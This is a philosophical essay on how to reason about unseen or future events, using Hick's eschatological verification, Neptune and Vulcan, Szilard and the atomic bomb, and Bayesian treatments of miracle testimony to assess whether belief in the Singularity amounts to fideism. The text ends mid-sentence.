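John Hick accepted, for the sake of argument, that a factual claim must be open to some test by experience, but replied that Christians could expect the test after death. In his parable, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)* recounts, two men travel the same road. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They expect the same things round the next bend, so nothing on the journey settles the question. But when they turn the last corner, it will be obvious which of them was right.

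Hick inferred that a claim can be verifiable if it is true without being falsifiable if it is false. The dead will find out if there is a heaven, but if death is the end, nobody will be there to learn that the believer was wrong. The parable does not quite fit this, because both travellers reach the last corner, and the one who expected nothing can see that he was right if nothing is there. Hick once allowed that a believer could be proved wrong after death by meeting an all-powerful and wholly evil being, but he left that passage out of the second edition of his book *Faith and Knowledge*.

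Hick holds that two experiences together would verify Christianity: the fulfilment of God's purpose for human beings, and communion with God as revealed in Christ. He thinks merely surviving death would not be enough, because an atheist could treat survival as a surprising fact of nature. Nielsen, in *Eschatological Verification* (1963), objects that nobody could recognise either experience without already understanding what "God" means, which is what Hick was supposed to explain. Hick compares the believer to a child who does not yet know what it is like to be an adult. Nielsen answers that children see adults every day. He adds that someone who met Jesus after death would have verified that Jesus exists, but not that he is the Son of God.

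Nielsen is right that a test is useless unless people can recognise the result, but he seems to set the standard for recognising it too high. If the dead woke in new bodies, in a world that matched the New Testament's promises in detail, they would have very strong evidence for Christianity even if they could not prove that God is infinite.

Hick's reply defends the view that Christianity makes a factual claim, which is a separate matter from whether anyone should believe that claim. The reply gives the living no evidence, and Hick did not say that it did. In *Eschatological Verification Reconsidered* (1977), he calls the world "religiously ambiguous", meaning that people can experience it either religiously or not.

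### Forecasts with and without a date

Forecasts can have the same asymmetry, depending on whether they have a date:

| Claim | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen by 2050 | People will know when it happens | People will know at the end of 2050 |
| It will happen one day | People will know when it happens | Nobody will ever be able to show it |
| It will never happen | Nobody will ever be able to show it | People will know when it happens |
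| Humanity will die out by 2050 | Nobody will be left to know | People will know at the end of 2050 |
| There is life after death | The dead will know | Nobody will know |

An undated forecast that something will happen is like Hick's road, in that events could confirm it but never refute it. A forecast of human extinction is the reverse, because people could observe only its failure. A date alone does not make a forecast testable. "Machines will be vastly more intelligent than humans by 2050" cannot be tested in 2050 unless people can agree on what counts as vastly more intelligent.

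Someone who repeatedly postpones a forecast is in much the same position as Flew's believer. Postponing it can be reasonable, but the forecaster should also lose some confidence that the event will ever happen. Suppose she gives an invention a 30% chance of arriving in the next decade, 30% in the decade after, 20% later still, and a 20% chance of never arriving. Her credence that it will ever arrive is 80%. If the first decade passes without it, the remaining possibilities add up to 70%, so that credence should fall to 50/70, or about 71%. After a second decade without it, her credence should fall to 20/40, or 50%.

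Waiting can count against an undated forecast, though never refute it, if the forecaster has said how likely the event was to have happened by now. If she has said only that it will happen "one day", nobody can work out how much less confident she should be.

The Singularity proposition has a deadline of a century from 2012, so it could be shown false in 2112. Almost nobody who read the chapter when it came out will be alive then. For those readers, a forecast with a distant date is nearly as hard to test as one with no date, so they have to rely on evidence about causes.

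### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated for it. One possible explanation was that Newton's law of gravity failed at great distances from the Sun, and another was that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed the planet existed and worked out where it had to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, received a letter from Le Verrier giving the position. He pointed a telescope there that night and found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position.

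Galileo and James Challis both observed Neptune before Galle did. Galileo recorded it as a star in 1612, and Challis saw it twice from Cambridge in August 1846 without realising what it was. So a thing remains unseen until somebody who looks at it also recognises it.

Before that night Neptune met condition (2), if a planet counts as a being. It did not meet condition (1), because its discovery gave astronomers new work and a new belief about the solar system but gave almost nobody else a reason to change their plans. It was also not distant in time, because it already existed. Astronomers were justified in believing in it because they had a well-tested theory, a measured discrepancy that the planet would explain, and a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, none of which the believer in the garden has.

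Even that combination can mislead people. Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than Newton's theory implied, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another unknown planet, closer to the Sun, was responsible. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Some thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet, which showed that this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

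Astronomers in 1860 had good reason to take Vulcan seriously, because Le Verrier, who proposed it, had used the same method to find Neptune. They also had good reason to lose confidence as the searches failed. Vulcan's supporters could have kept saying the planet was smaller and darker than they had thought, but that would have made their claim less credible, just as the believer's claim becomes less credible when he says his gardener can't be detected.

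### The atomic bomb before it existed

In 1913 H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in Berlin in 1932. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that it impressed him, but that he took it as fiction and did not ask himself whether such a thing could happen. He had no reason to, because Wells's lucky guess that artificial radioactivity would be discovered in 1933, though almost exactly right, was not evidence that atomic bombs would work.

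In September 1933 Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford stressed that he was referring to what could be done with present means and knowledge. That limited claim was correct. But according to a biography that Szilard's editors quote, Rutherford added that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to any commercial extent, a prediction that needed far more evidence than he had.

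Szilard was thinking about the speech as he crossed a London street when he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom of some element could absorb one neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, then split and release two, those two could split more atoms, and in a large enough mass the reaction would sustain itself. The reasoning was sound, but he knew of no such element. He suspected beryllium and was wrong, partly because physicists had published an incorrect mass for helium. He could not interest his colleagues in a search through all 92 elements.

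Leo Szilard's evidence justified only low confidence that an atomic bomb was possible, but he knew from reading H. G. Wells how destructive one could be, and secrecy had little downside. So he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

By December 1938 another candidate, indium, had failed, and Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard that Otto Hahn in Berlin had split uranium, and he cancelled his letter. The mechanism was now clear, but nobody yet knew whether uranium released extra neutrons when it split, as Edward Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories. If each split released two neutrons that went on to split other nuclei, the reaction would multiply about a thousandfold in ten steps and about a millionfold in twenty. Some eighty steps would be enough to split every nucleus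 in a kilogram of uranium.

Enrico Fermi, who had also thought of the possibility, put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% and called it remote. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, objected that 10% is not remote when people may die of it. Without disputing Fermi's estimate, Rabi was saying that it was already high enough to call for precautions. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book warning about superhuman AI, retells their exchange.

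In March 1939, physicists learned that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. According to *Leo Szilard*, published by the US Department of Energy's OSTI, Szilard's experiment, Fermi's and one in France all confirmed this. Physicists had measured the most important cause of a possible bomb six years before anyone built one, but they still did not know whether they could make one work. Natural uranium will not explode, so the builders had to separate a rare form of it or manufacture plutonium.

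The bomb meets condition (1), since a government that knew it was coming would have had reason to change its plans for war. It meets condition (2) in the broader 2011 sense, because nobody had observed one. Under the 2012 wording, it meets condition (2) only if "beings" includes weapons. In 1933 it was also distant in time.

People who believed an atomic bomb was possible could affect whether one was built, whereas no one can change a past event by believing in it. Szilard tried to persuade physicists to keep their results from Germany, but the French team published theirs. He then drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed in August 1939, which helped start the American effort to build the bomb. His warning made the weapon he feared more likely, though he had mainly hoped to prevent Germany from building it first.

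The story is a good example of reasoning about something that does not exist yet, but a poor guide to how often such reasoning succeeds. People tell it because Szilard turned out to be right, and they seldom tell stories about physicists who worried for years about weapons that nobody could build.

### How an event becomes less unseen

A weighty proposition can gradually stop being unseen. The atomic bomb was wholly unseen in 1933. By the end of March 1939 physicists had observed uranium splitting and releasing neutrons, and in December 1942 a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction. Each step let people observe more of what a bomb required. Some current AI systems might similarly let people observe more of what vastly superhuman machines would require. On 16 July 1945 the first test explosion, in New Mexico, removed the remaining doubt for the people who watched it.

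An event can become less distant without becoming less unseen, as the imagined arrival of aliens in 2020 did while that year approached. Conversely, if the ground around Vesuvius began to swell, volcanologists could observe the early stages of an eruption without knowing whether it was weeks or decades away.

Whether something is unseen also depends on who is looking. For three weeks after the test in New Mexico, a few hundred people had seen an atomic explosion, while most of the world did not know such a bomb was possible. Bringsjord and colleagues remark that superintelligent machines might remain invisible after they arrive. If a company kept such a machine secret, outsiders would be in much the same position as the public in July 1945, and could look for evidence in the company's staff, purchases and electricity use. If the machine itself hid but still affected markets or computer networks,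 investigators might infer its existence as Le Verrier inferred Neptune's.

But someone could also claim that the machines had arrived and made no difference that anyone could ever detect. The Singularity proposition would then be like the claim about the invisible gardener, and 2112 could pass without refuting it. Rational agents would also have very little reason to change their behaviour because of it.

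## Three standards for believing: argument, perception and faith

Le Verrier and Szilard both took seriously something nobody had seen, and both could give reasons that other scientists could check. In their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Bringsjord and colleagues recognise only deductive argument, direct perception and faith as bases for believing a weighty and unseen proposition. They argue that people who expect the Singularity have neither an adequate argument nor any perception of it, and so must be relying on faith. This conclusion follows only if there is no other basis for belief, so it depends on how they define these three.

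### Chisholm's scale

Bringsjord and colleagues grade propositions on a scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, citing the 1977 edition of his *Theory of Knowledge*. Their version has nine points, from "certain" down to "certainly false". The midpoint, "counterbalanced", describes a proposition that a perfectly rational agnostic would not bet on or against. They skip the four points below the midpoint because no rationalist or empiricist would believe a proposition graded that low.

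Chisholm himself asks whether believing, disbelieving or suspending judgement is most reasonable, given their evidence, for a person who wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. The table sets the chapter's four positive points beside the closest of Chisholm's 1977 definitions, as reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*.

| Point on the chapter's scale | Example | Closest level in Chisholm's 1977 text |
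|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1, or "I exist" | Certain: beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing else is more reasonable to believe |
| Evident | There is a cup in front of me (believed by a healthy, sober person who sees it) | Evident: beyond reasonable doubt, and only certainties are more reasonable to believe |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Jones is guilty of murder, on evidence strong enough to convict him | Beyond reasonable doubt: believing is more reasonable than suspending judgement |
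| Probable | Jones is guilty, on evidence that makes it likely but is too weak to convict him | Some presumption in its favour: believing is more reasonable than disbelieving |

The two lists do not quite match. In 1977 Chisholm had a fifth positive level, "acceptable", between the bottom two in the table, for propositions where suspending judgement is no more reasonable than believing. *Strength Factors* (2017), which turns his definitions into formal logic, also has five positive levels but puts "acceptable" at the bottom. By the 1989 edition Chisholm had thirteen levels in all. Removing "obvious", "epistemically in the clear" and their negative counterparts leaves the chapter's nine.

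The mismatch matters most at the lowest positive level. Chisholm's example is the proposition that the Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now. The Pope is in Rome on most days, so believing the proposition is more reasonable than disbelieving it. But Chisholm thinks suspending judgement is more reasonable still, because something could take the Pope elsewhere that day. So a proposition can be more likely true than false and still not be one that a person should believe.

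Chisholm is also a little stricter about perception. According to a principle quoted in *Chisholm's Epistemology*, if someone believes they are perceiving something and has no ground for doubt, it is beyond reasonable doubt for them that they are perceiving it. Support from other beliefs can then raise this from beyond reasonable doubt to evident, but the sightings of Vulcan never got that support.

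### The three standards

In this framework, rationalism is the view that anyone who believes a weighty and unseen proposition needs a deductive argument for it, with formally valid steps and premises that are each at least probable. Bringsjord and colleagues divide rationalism by the strength of the premises. Strong rationalism requires premises that are certain, which makes the argument a proof. Moderate rationalism requires premises that are at least evident, and weak rationalism accepts merely probable ones. The believer must also have the argument "on hand", which seems to mean having it personally rather than relying on someone else who has it.

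Strong rationalism, which the three authors themselves hold, is a very strict position. Suppose astronomers track an asteroid for years and calculate that it will hit the Earth in 2040. Their calculation depends on measurements and on a theory of gravity, neither of which is certain in the way that 1 = 1 is. A strong rationalist therefore could not believe the asteroid was coming, though she could still leave the area. In his reply to the chapter, Vinge wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics.

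Empiricism here is the view that to believe in a being or event, a person must have perceived it directly with normally working senses, or perhaps have validly deduced it from such perceptions. Philosophers usually use the word more broadly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best-known empiricists (Locke, Berkeley and Hume) held that experience makes beliefs about the outside world probable but not certain. They did not limit belief to what a person has directly perceived.

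On the narrow definition, nobody can be an empiricist about the future, because nobody can perceive an event before it happens. On 15 July 1945, the physicists in New Mexico had experience with chain reactions in reactors and a finished bomb on a tower, but they had not perceived an atomic explosion, so their evidence, however good, did not meet the standard. Every forecast of something new fails the empiricist test, including the correct ones, so failing it is not a particular weakness of belief in the Singularity.

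Fideism, the third standard, calls for belief despite little or no evidence. The test is that every argument for the proposition contains at least one claim that is counterbalanced or worse. Fideists range from timid ones, who rely on a premise that is only counterbalanced, to brave ones, who believe contradictions.

### The weakest link

In a footnote, Bringsjord and colleagues state the weakest-link principle, that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. They use it to show that one counterbalanced premise makes a belief wishful thinking, however good the other premises are. The principle is correct only as an upper limit. An argument can be much weaker than its weakest premise, but it can't be stronger, because several claims can't be more likely to be true together than the least likely of them is alone.

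Suppose the shopkeeper's town depends on a sluice gate, a flood wall and a set of pumps, and is certain to flood if all three fail. He argues that the gate will fail, the wall will fail and the pumps will fail, so the town will flood. Chisholm's levels have no numbers attached, but a credence of 0.7 in each premise would surely count as "probable". If the three failures are independent, the probability that all the premises are true is

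0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

Each premise is probable, yet the chance that at least one of them is false is about two in three. If he has a credence of 0.9 in each, the result is 0.729, and the argument does make the flood probable. The more premises an argument has, the more probable each must be:

| Number of independent premises | Credence needed in each for an even chance that all are true |
|---|---|
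| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Weak rationalism applies to the premises one at a time, so it would allow the shopkeeper to believe in a flood based on an argument that supports it only to 34%. The obvious fix is to require that the premises be probable together. Moderate rationalism has a milder version of the problem, since twenty independent premises at 0.95 have a joint probability of only 0.36. Strong rationalism avoids the problem because premises that each have a probability of 1 also have a joint probability of 1.

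The flood's probability is at least 34%, because the river might also rise high enough to come over a sound wall, and the town would then flood even though one of his premises was false. The argument is too weak to make the flood probable, but this does not show that the flood is improbable. Even 34% is far above the 2.5% at which he should buy sandbags.

Whether the premises are independent makes a large difference. If one contractor built the gate, the wall and the pumps, and did either good work on everything or bad work on everything, they will all fail together or all hold. The chance that all three fail is then 70%. This is the only case in which the weakest premise gives the exact strength of the argument. Suppose instead that all three are broken and the council can afford to repair one. There is a 30% chance that it will repair the gate, 30% the wall, 30% the pumps, and 10% that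 it will repair nothing. Each still has a 70% chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail is 10%.

Three premises at 0.7 can therefore have a joint probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, and three at 0.9 anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. To find the right figure, one has to ask how probable each premise is if the earlier ones are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

If three failures, starting with the gate's, each have a 70% chance when considered separately, but each one makes the next 90% likely, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.57. A critic who multiplies the three separate figures would get about 0.34, which is too low, and a supporter who quotes the lowest of them would get 0.7, which is too high.

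### Other grounds for belief

Much of what people believe about the unseen comes from reasoning that is neither deduction nor perception, such as induction from trends. The introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses* describes a popular case for the Singularity, the "Argument from Acceleration", as inductive. Its premises are that technological progress has long been speeding up and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several decades. The argument meets the standard of neither deduction nor perception, because the past record does not logically guarantee that the trend will continue and nobody has perceived the coming decades.

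Inference to the best explanation, which justified belief in Neptune before Galle found it, is also missing. Testimony has no clear place either, though most people who believe that the Sun will burn out are taking astronomers' word for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reason and Religious Commitment* treats argument, experience and testimony as separate ways of defending a religious commitment, and its "way of argument" includes both inductive and deductive arguments.

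Even Clifford does not fit the scheme. He allowed people to believe things beyond their own experience if they inferred them from that experience by assuming that nature is uniform, and he wrote at length about when to trust other people's word. So he was neither a rationalist nor an empiricist in this sense, but it would be absurd to call him a fideist.

Bringsjord and colleagues could reply that any inductive argument becomes deductive if one adds a premise. "Progress has accelerated for a century, so it will accelerate for another twenty years" becomes valid with the premise "if progress has accelerated for a century, it will accelerate for another twenty years". The same can be done with testimony, using a premise such as "if nearly all astronomers say so, it is true". Weak rationalism would then include induction, explanation and testimony, and the three standards might well cover all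 the options.

This is the best defence of the framework, but formal logic can't settle whether the added premise is probable. That depends entirely on how good the original induction was. Someone who wants to show that a forecaster is a fideist then has to examine the trend itself and argue that it has no more than an even chance of continuing, because pointing out that the forecaster has no proof is no longer enough.

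The chapter's examples suggest a looser scheme. The chapter calls Richard Swinburne's case for the Incarnation (the doctrine that God became a human being in Jesus) a "formidable empiricist argument". Nobody alive has perceived the Incarnation, and Swinburne argues for its probability from historical and philosophical evidence. Elsewhere, the chapter counts his case for God's existence as weak rationalism, because he claims only that God's existence is more probable than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that case as a Bayesian one that relies on the combined effect of several arguments, each of which raises the probability that God exists.

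In a combined case of this sort, someone who tests each argument separately may also wrongly conclude that there is no good argument. Suppose the shopkeeper has a credence of 0.2 that the dam above the town has cracked. Three neighbours who have not spoken to one another each tell him that it has, and each is three times as likely to report a crack if there is one as if there is not. After the first report alone his odds are 3 to 4, a credence of about 43%, so an argument that relied on that neighbour being right would have a premise with a credence below 50%. After all three reports his odds are 27 to 4, a credence of about 87%.

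If Swinburne's reasoning from historical evidence counts as empiricist, then reasoning from measured trends should too, and believers in the Singularity might have an empiricist case. If his reasoning does not count, the chapter has put one of its main examples in the wrong category.

Some philosophers of religion, including Alvin Plantinga and William Alston, hold that an experience can make it reasonable to believe in God directly, without inferring it from anything else, just as people believe that it is snowing outside. Alston points out that any attempt to show that the senses are reliable relies on the senses, and that people accept them anyway because the practice is so well established. He thinks established religious practices can be defended in the same way. The chapter's empiricism covers only ordinary sense perception, so such a believer would count as a fideist unless they also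 had an argument. This gap matters for religion but hardly for forecasts, which are rarely based on a claimed experience of the future.

### Mistaken believers and fideists

The 2011 abstract soon drew an objection on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss rationality and AI. In the comments on a post by jfm (2011), *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a reader called Normal_Anomaly argued that most people there who expected the Singularity thought they needed evidence and had it, whereas a fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary. So even if they had no good evidence, they were at worst wrong, not fideists.

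The best reply comes from the parenthetical test in the 2012 definition. It applies to the arguments themselves, whatever believers think of them. This has some appeal, because people often overrate their own evidence. Clifford's shipowner sincerely thought his ship was sound, but nobody would let his opinion of his reasons settle whether they were good.

However, the test also counts as fideists people whom nobody would call that. Suppose a volcanologist makes an arithmetic error and announces that an eruption is probable, when her readings leave it counterbalanced. If there is no other argument for an eruption, she meets the test for fideism. But she will withdraw the forecast as soon as a colleague shows her the error, whereas someone who thinks that faith needs no evidence would have no reason to. The main clause of the definition, about what one ought to believe despite a lack of evidence,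 describes only the second person.

Another difficulty is that Chisholm's levels always apply to a particular person, because they depend on that person's evidence. A claim about a new engine may be probable for an engineer who has seen the test results and counterbalanced for a neighbour who has only heard rumours. So a critic cannot grade "every argument" for a proposition once and apply the result to everyone who believes it. The critic would have to show that the argument fails even on the evidence of the best-informed believers.

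Axtell (2019) explains in *Scaling the 'Brick Wall'* that scholars of religion use the word "fideism" in more than one way. The theologian Olli-Pekka Vainio defines it as the view that reason is more or less irrelevant to religious belief, or even that faith is stronger when reason cannot support it. Terence Penelhum distinguishes sceptical fideists, who hold that religious knowledge is impossible but that belief can still be responsible, from conformist fideists, who take the authority of the surrounding religion for granted.

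Axtell thinks these discussions often mix up two claims. Prescriptive fideism is a doctrine about how the faithful should think. Descriptive fideism is the psychological claim that people acquire and keep their beliefs through passionate attachment, without being guided by evidence and argument. Normal_Anomaly's objection works against the prescriptive charge, since someone who thinks they need evidence does not hold the doctrine, but it leaves the descriptive charge unanswered, because people can be attached to a belief while sincerely thinking that the evidence persuaded them. Finding a weak premise in believers' arguments does not establish the descriptive charge, however, because it is a claim about what moves them, which Axtell says psychologists could test.

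The chapter's model fideist is the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Bringsjord and colleagues say he recommended believing contradictions, for example that Abraham was obliged to kill his son Isaac and also obliged not to. If that is right, he easily meets their definition. But *Fear and Trembling*, the book they cite, has a fictional narrator, Johannes de Silentio, who admires Abraham and admits he cannot understand him. The narrator also asks whether a duty to God can suspend an ordinary moral duty. If it can, Abraham was obliged only to kill Isaac, and there is no contradiction.

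Kierkegaard fits the broader definitions better. Another of his fictional authors, Johannes Climacus, describes faith as holding on passionately to something objectively uncertain, and thinks that proof would leave no room for faith. This is close to Vainio's definition, but very unlike the attitude of a forecaster who expects a graph, even a poor one, to convince people.

### Religious structure and religious motives

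A belief can resemble a religious belief in what it is about, or in why people hold it. The astronomers who forecast an asteroid impact in 2040 believe in something weighty, unseen and distant in time, but they believe it because of their calculations. A man might believe that an ancient city stood on a certain hill only because his scripture places it there, although the claim is not very weighty and could easily be checked by digging. Bringsjord and colleagues claim only that belief in the Singularity has a religious structure, while other writers have examined why people hold it.

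In her chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares religious belief with "techno-supernaturalism", the expectation that people will survive death as software, which she finds in the work of Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hans Moravec and Frank Tipler. Some of the parallels are close. Bostrom writes of a happiness beyond anything humans can imagine, and the medieval rabbi Maimonides wrote much the same about the life to come. Moravec and Tipler expect vastly powerful machines to bring back the dead, and Proudfoot asks why such machines would bother. She also cites terror management theory, which holds that people ease their fear of death by believing in immortality. She suggests that belief in the Singularity can serve the same purpose, though she adds in a note that this does not make the belief false.

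Proudfoot takes two more direct examples of faith from Kurzweil. He holds that a person is a pattern of information, which would survive if someone copied it into a computer. He concedes that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him, but he keeps the theory as his "personal philosophy". He also says that no objective test can show that something is conscious, but that he would accept an uploaded mind as conscious if it seemed to be. Proudfoot compares the first attitude to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false, and the second to Luther's advice to believe without consulting reason.

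The comparison with Voltaire is too harsh, because philosophers often keep a theory while they look for an answer to an objection. The comparison with Luther is fairer, since Kurzweil says his position is philosophical and not scientific, although people accept one another's consciousness on much the same basis. Both examples are about whether an uploaded person would survive. The Singularity proposition does not include uploading, so a person could reject everything Kurzweil says about immortality and still expect vastly superhuman machines.

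In his reply to Proudfoot, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen goes further and says that the religious hope directly inspired the technological one. He notes that Tipler is a devout Catholic and argues that even atheists cannot escape the influence of an idea as widespread as the afterlife. He may be right, but an idea's origin is poor evidence of whether it is correct. The post by jfm discussed an article that traced such thinking to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian, and one commenter asked whether geometers must all be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one.

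In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler examines a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. The post caused uproar and anxiety on the forum. Singler connects it with older religious arguments. She also treats the expectation that the Singularity will be a being with its own aims as an example of implicit religion, meaning a commitment that works like a religion among people who regard themselves as secular. She finds this striking in a community that sets rationality against religion.

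Her case is good evidence that some people react to the idea of superintelligence much as others have reacted to the idea of a judging God. It is weak evidence about people who expect such machines and feel no awe or dread, and the forum's anxiety is no evidence about whether anyone will build one. The many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager also applies to the thought experiment, since one can just as easily imagine a machine that punishes the people who did help.

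## Miracle claims as worked examples

We can ask how probable the evidence makes a belief, whatever attracts people to it. The Resurrection is a good example to practise on, because philosophers have argued about it for nearly three centuries and several have made numerical estimates. Most of those estimates concern only the physical event, that Jesus was dead for about thirty-six hours and then came to life again in the same body.

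### Hume on testimony

In 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume published the best-known argument against believing in miracles. His essay "Of Miracles" defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. People accept a law of nature because their experience has always agreed with it, so all that experience counts against a report that something broke it. The only evidence for the report is the word of witnesses, who sometimes lie or make mistakes. Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish".

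Parts of the essay suggest that no testimony could be good enough. Hume writes that uniform experience amounts to a "full proof" against any miracle, and if he meant that a miracle has zero probability, no evidence could raise it. But an event can have a probability above zero even if nobody has seen one like it, as an atomic explosion did before 16 July 1945. Reasonable Faith, the website of the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, adds that Hume considered only how improbable a resurrection is beforehand and neglected how well it would explain the evidence.

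Hume is on firmer ground if his conclusion is a comparison between two probabilities. Testimony makes a miracle more probable than not only if

P(miracle and testimony) > P(no miracle and testimony)

The left side cannot be larger than the probability of the miracle, so false testimony of that kind has to be even rarer than the miracle.

Timothy and Lydia McGrew (2009), in *The Argument from Miracles*, accept this but think it trivial, because it only requires that the evidence make the event more probable than not. They quote the philosopher of science John Earman, who notes that Hume's Christian opponents already knew they needed very strong evidence. The McGrews are right that the comparison does not refute any particular report. But it is easy to forget, because someone who thinks only about how rarely an honest woman is wrong will overlook the rarity of resurrections.

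Hume also thought that most reports were not worth examining. In a letter he asks whether "a man of sense" should "run after every silly tale of witches or hobgoblins or fairies". Whether to investigate is a decision about how to spend one's time, so it depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A low prior probability can be a good reason not to look at the evidence, but it does not show that the evidence is weak.

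### One witness and three

Suppose that a miracle has a prior probability of one in a million, and that a witness has a 99% chance of reporting it if it happened and a 1% chance of reporting it if it did not. By Bayes' rule, her report multiplies the odds by 99, from 1:999,999 to 99:999,999. The probability of the miracle is then only about 0.01%.

Counting reports over a million separate occasions shows why the probability is so low even with such a reliable witness. The miracle happens on one occasion, and she almost certainly reports it. On the other 999,999 she makes about 10,000 false reports. Any given report from her therefore has roughly one chance in 10,000 of being true.

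More witnesses improve the odds quickly if each has the same record and they make their mistakes independently:

| Independent witnesses | Bayes factor | Probability of the miracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1% |
| 3 | 970,299 | 49% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 | 99% |

With three witnesses, the chance that all are wrong is one in a million, so false testimony is almost exactly as improbable as the miracle. A fourth witness makes the miracle likely enough to believe for most purposes. Testimony can therefore establish a very improbable event, as Hume's critics maintain.

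An error rate of 1% is probably too high for these witnesses. The rate that matters is the chance that someone would report this particular miracle if it had not happened, and a person who is wrong about 1% of things would falsely report a resurrection after far fewer than 1% of funerals. Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's work after his death, made a similar point against Hume with the example of a lottery. Suppose a newspaper that misprints 1% of results reports that ticket 4,816,203 has won a draw with ten million tickets. The prior probability was one in ten million, yet readers can be about 99% sure of the result, because a misprint could have given any of the other numbers and was very unlikely to give this one.

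The lottery example is too favourable to miracles, however, because misprints are more or less random, while people who invent or exaggerate a story tend to choose something wonderful. The right error rate for a miracle report therefore depends on the witness and the circumstances.

### Witnesses who copy one another

Now suppose the second and third witnesses merely repeat what the first told them. They would do this whether or not the miracle had happened, so their reports have a Bayes factor of 1 and the probability stays at 0.01%.

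Even a suspicion of copying does a great deal of damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the other two copied the first witness and a 90% chance that all three are independent. If there was no miracle, the chance of getting three reports of one is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001

If there was no miracle, nearly all of the chance of getting three reports comes from the possibility of copying. If there was a miracle, the chance of three reports is about 0.97, so the Bayes factor falls from 970,299 to about 970, and the probability of the miracle falls from 49% to about 0.1%. If the chance of copying is only 1%, the probability of the miracle is still no more than about 1%.

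Adding witnesses does not solve the problem if they might all have copied the same person. With a 1% chance of that, the chance of unanimous false testimony is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, however many people testify. The Bayes factor therefore cannot exceed 10,000, which is too small to raise the probability of this miracle above 1%.

### Swinburne's calculation

The prior of one in a million was only an assumption. Richard Swinburne thinks the right prior depends on whether there is a God, because only God could set aside the laws of nature and raise a dead man. In *The Resurrection of God Incarnate*, Swinburne (2003) complains that New Testament scholars who leave God out of their reasoning ignore "95 per cent of the relevant evidence".

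He therefore starts with the probability that God exists and would become incarnate. The historical evidence, as Swinburne describes it, is that one prophet in history, and only one, is a serious candidate both for having lived as God incarnate would and for having risen from the dead. He gives four rough figures:

| Input | Value | Swinburne's reason |
|---|---|---|
| God exists, on evidence apart from the history of Jesus | 1/2 | The universe, its laws and human minds, weighed against suffering |
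| God becomes incarnate, if he exists | 1/2 | To share human suffering, atone for sins and teach people how to live |
| The historical evidence would be this good, if God becomes incarnate | 1/10 | It is largely what one would expect, though Jesus might have made his divinity plainer |
| The historical evidence would be this good, if God does not become incarnate | 1/1,000 | Both kinds of evidence are very unlikely to point to the same man by chance, and God would not deceive people |

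The probability that God becomes incarnate is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, which leaves 3/4 for the possibility that he does not. So:

- incarnation and this evidence: 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.025
- no incarnation and this evidence: 3/4 × 1/1,000 = 0.00075

Given the evidence, the probability of an incarnation is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.00075), or about 97%. Swinburne adds that if God did become incarnate, he almost certainly did so in Jesus, and Jesus's life almost certainly ended in the Resurrection. He therefore assigns the same probability of about 97% to the whole claim that Jesus was God incarnate and rose from the dead.

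He also calculates how much a critic would have to change one of these figures to bring the result below 50%. With the others unchanged, the critic would have to lower the prior probability of an incarnation from 25% to less than 1%, lower the 1/10 to less than 3/1,000, or raise the 1/1,000 to more than 1/30. The McGrews report that the philosopher Michael Martin replaced the 1/1,000 with 1/500 and thought even 1/500 absurdly low. That change alone would reduce the result only to 94%.

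The calculation looks less robust when several figures change together. Suppose a critic halves each of the first three inputs, to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/20, and raises the last one to 1/200. Together, these changes reduce the result to 40%, which none of them would do alone.

A review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Resurrection of God Incarnate*, disputes three of the four inputs:

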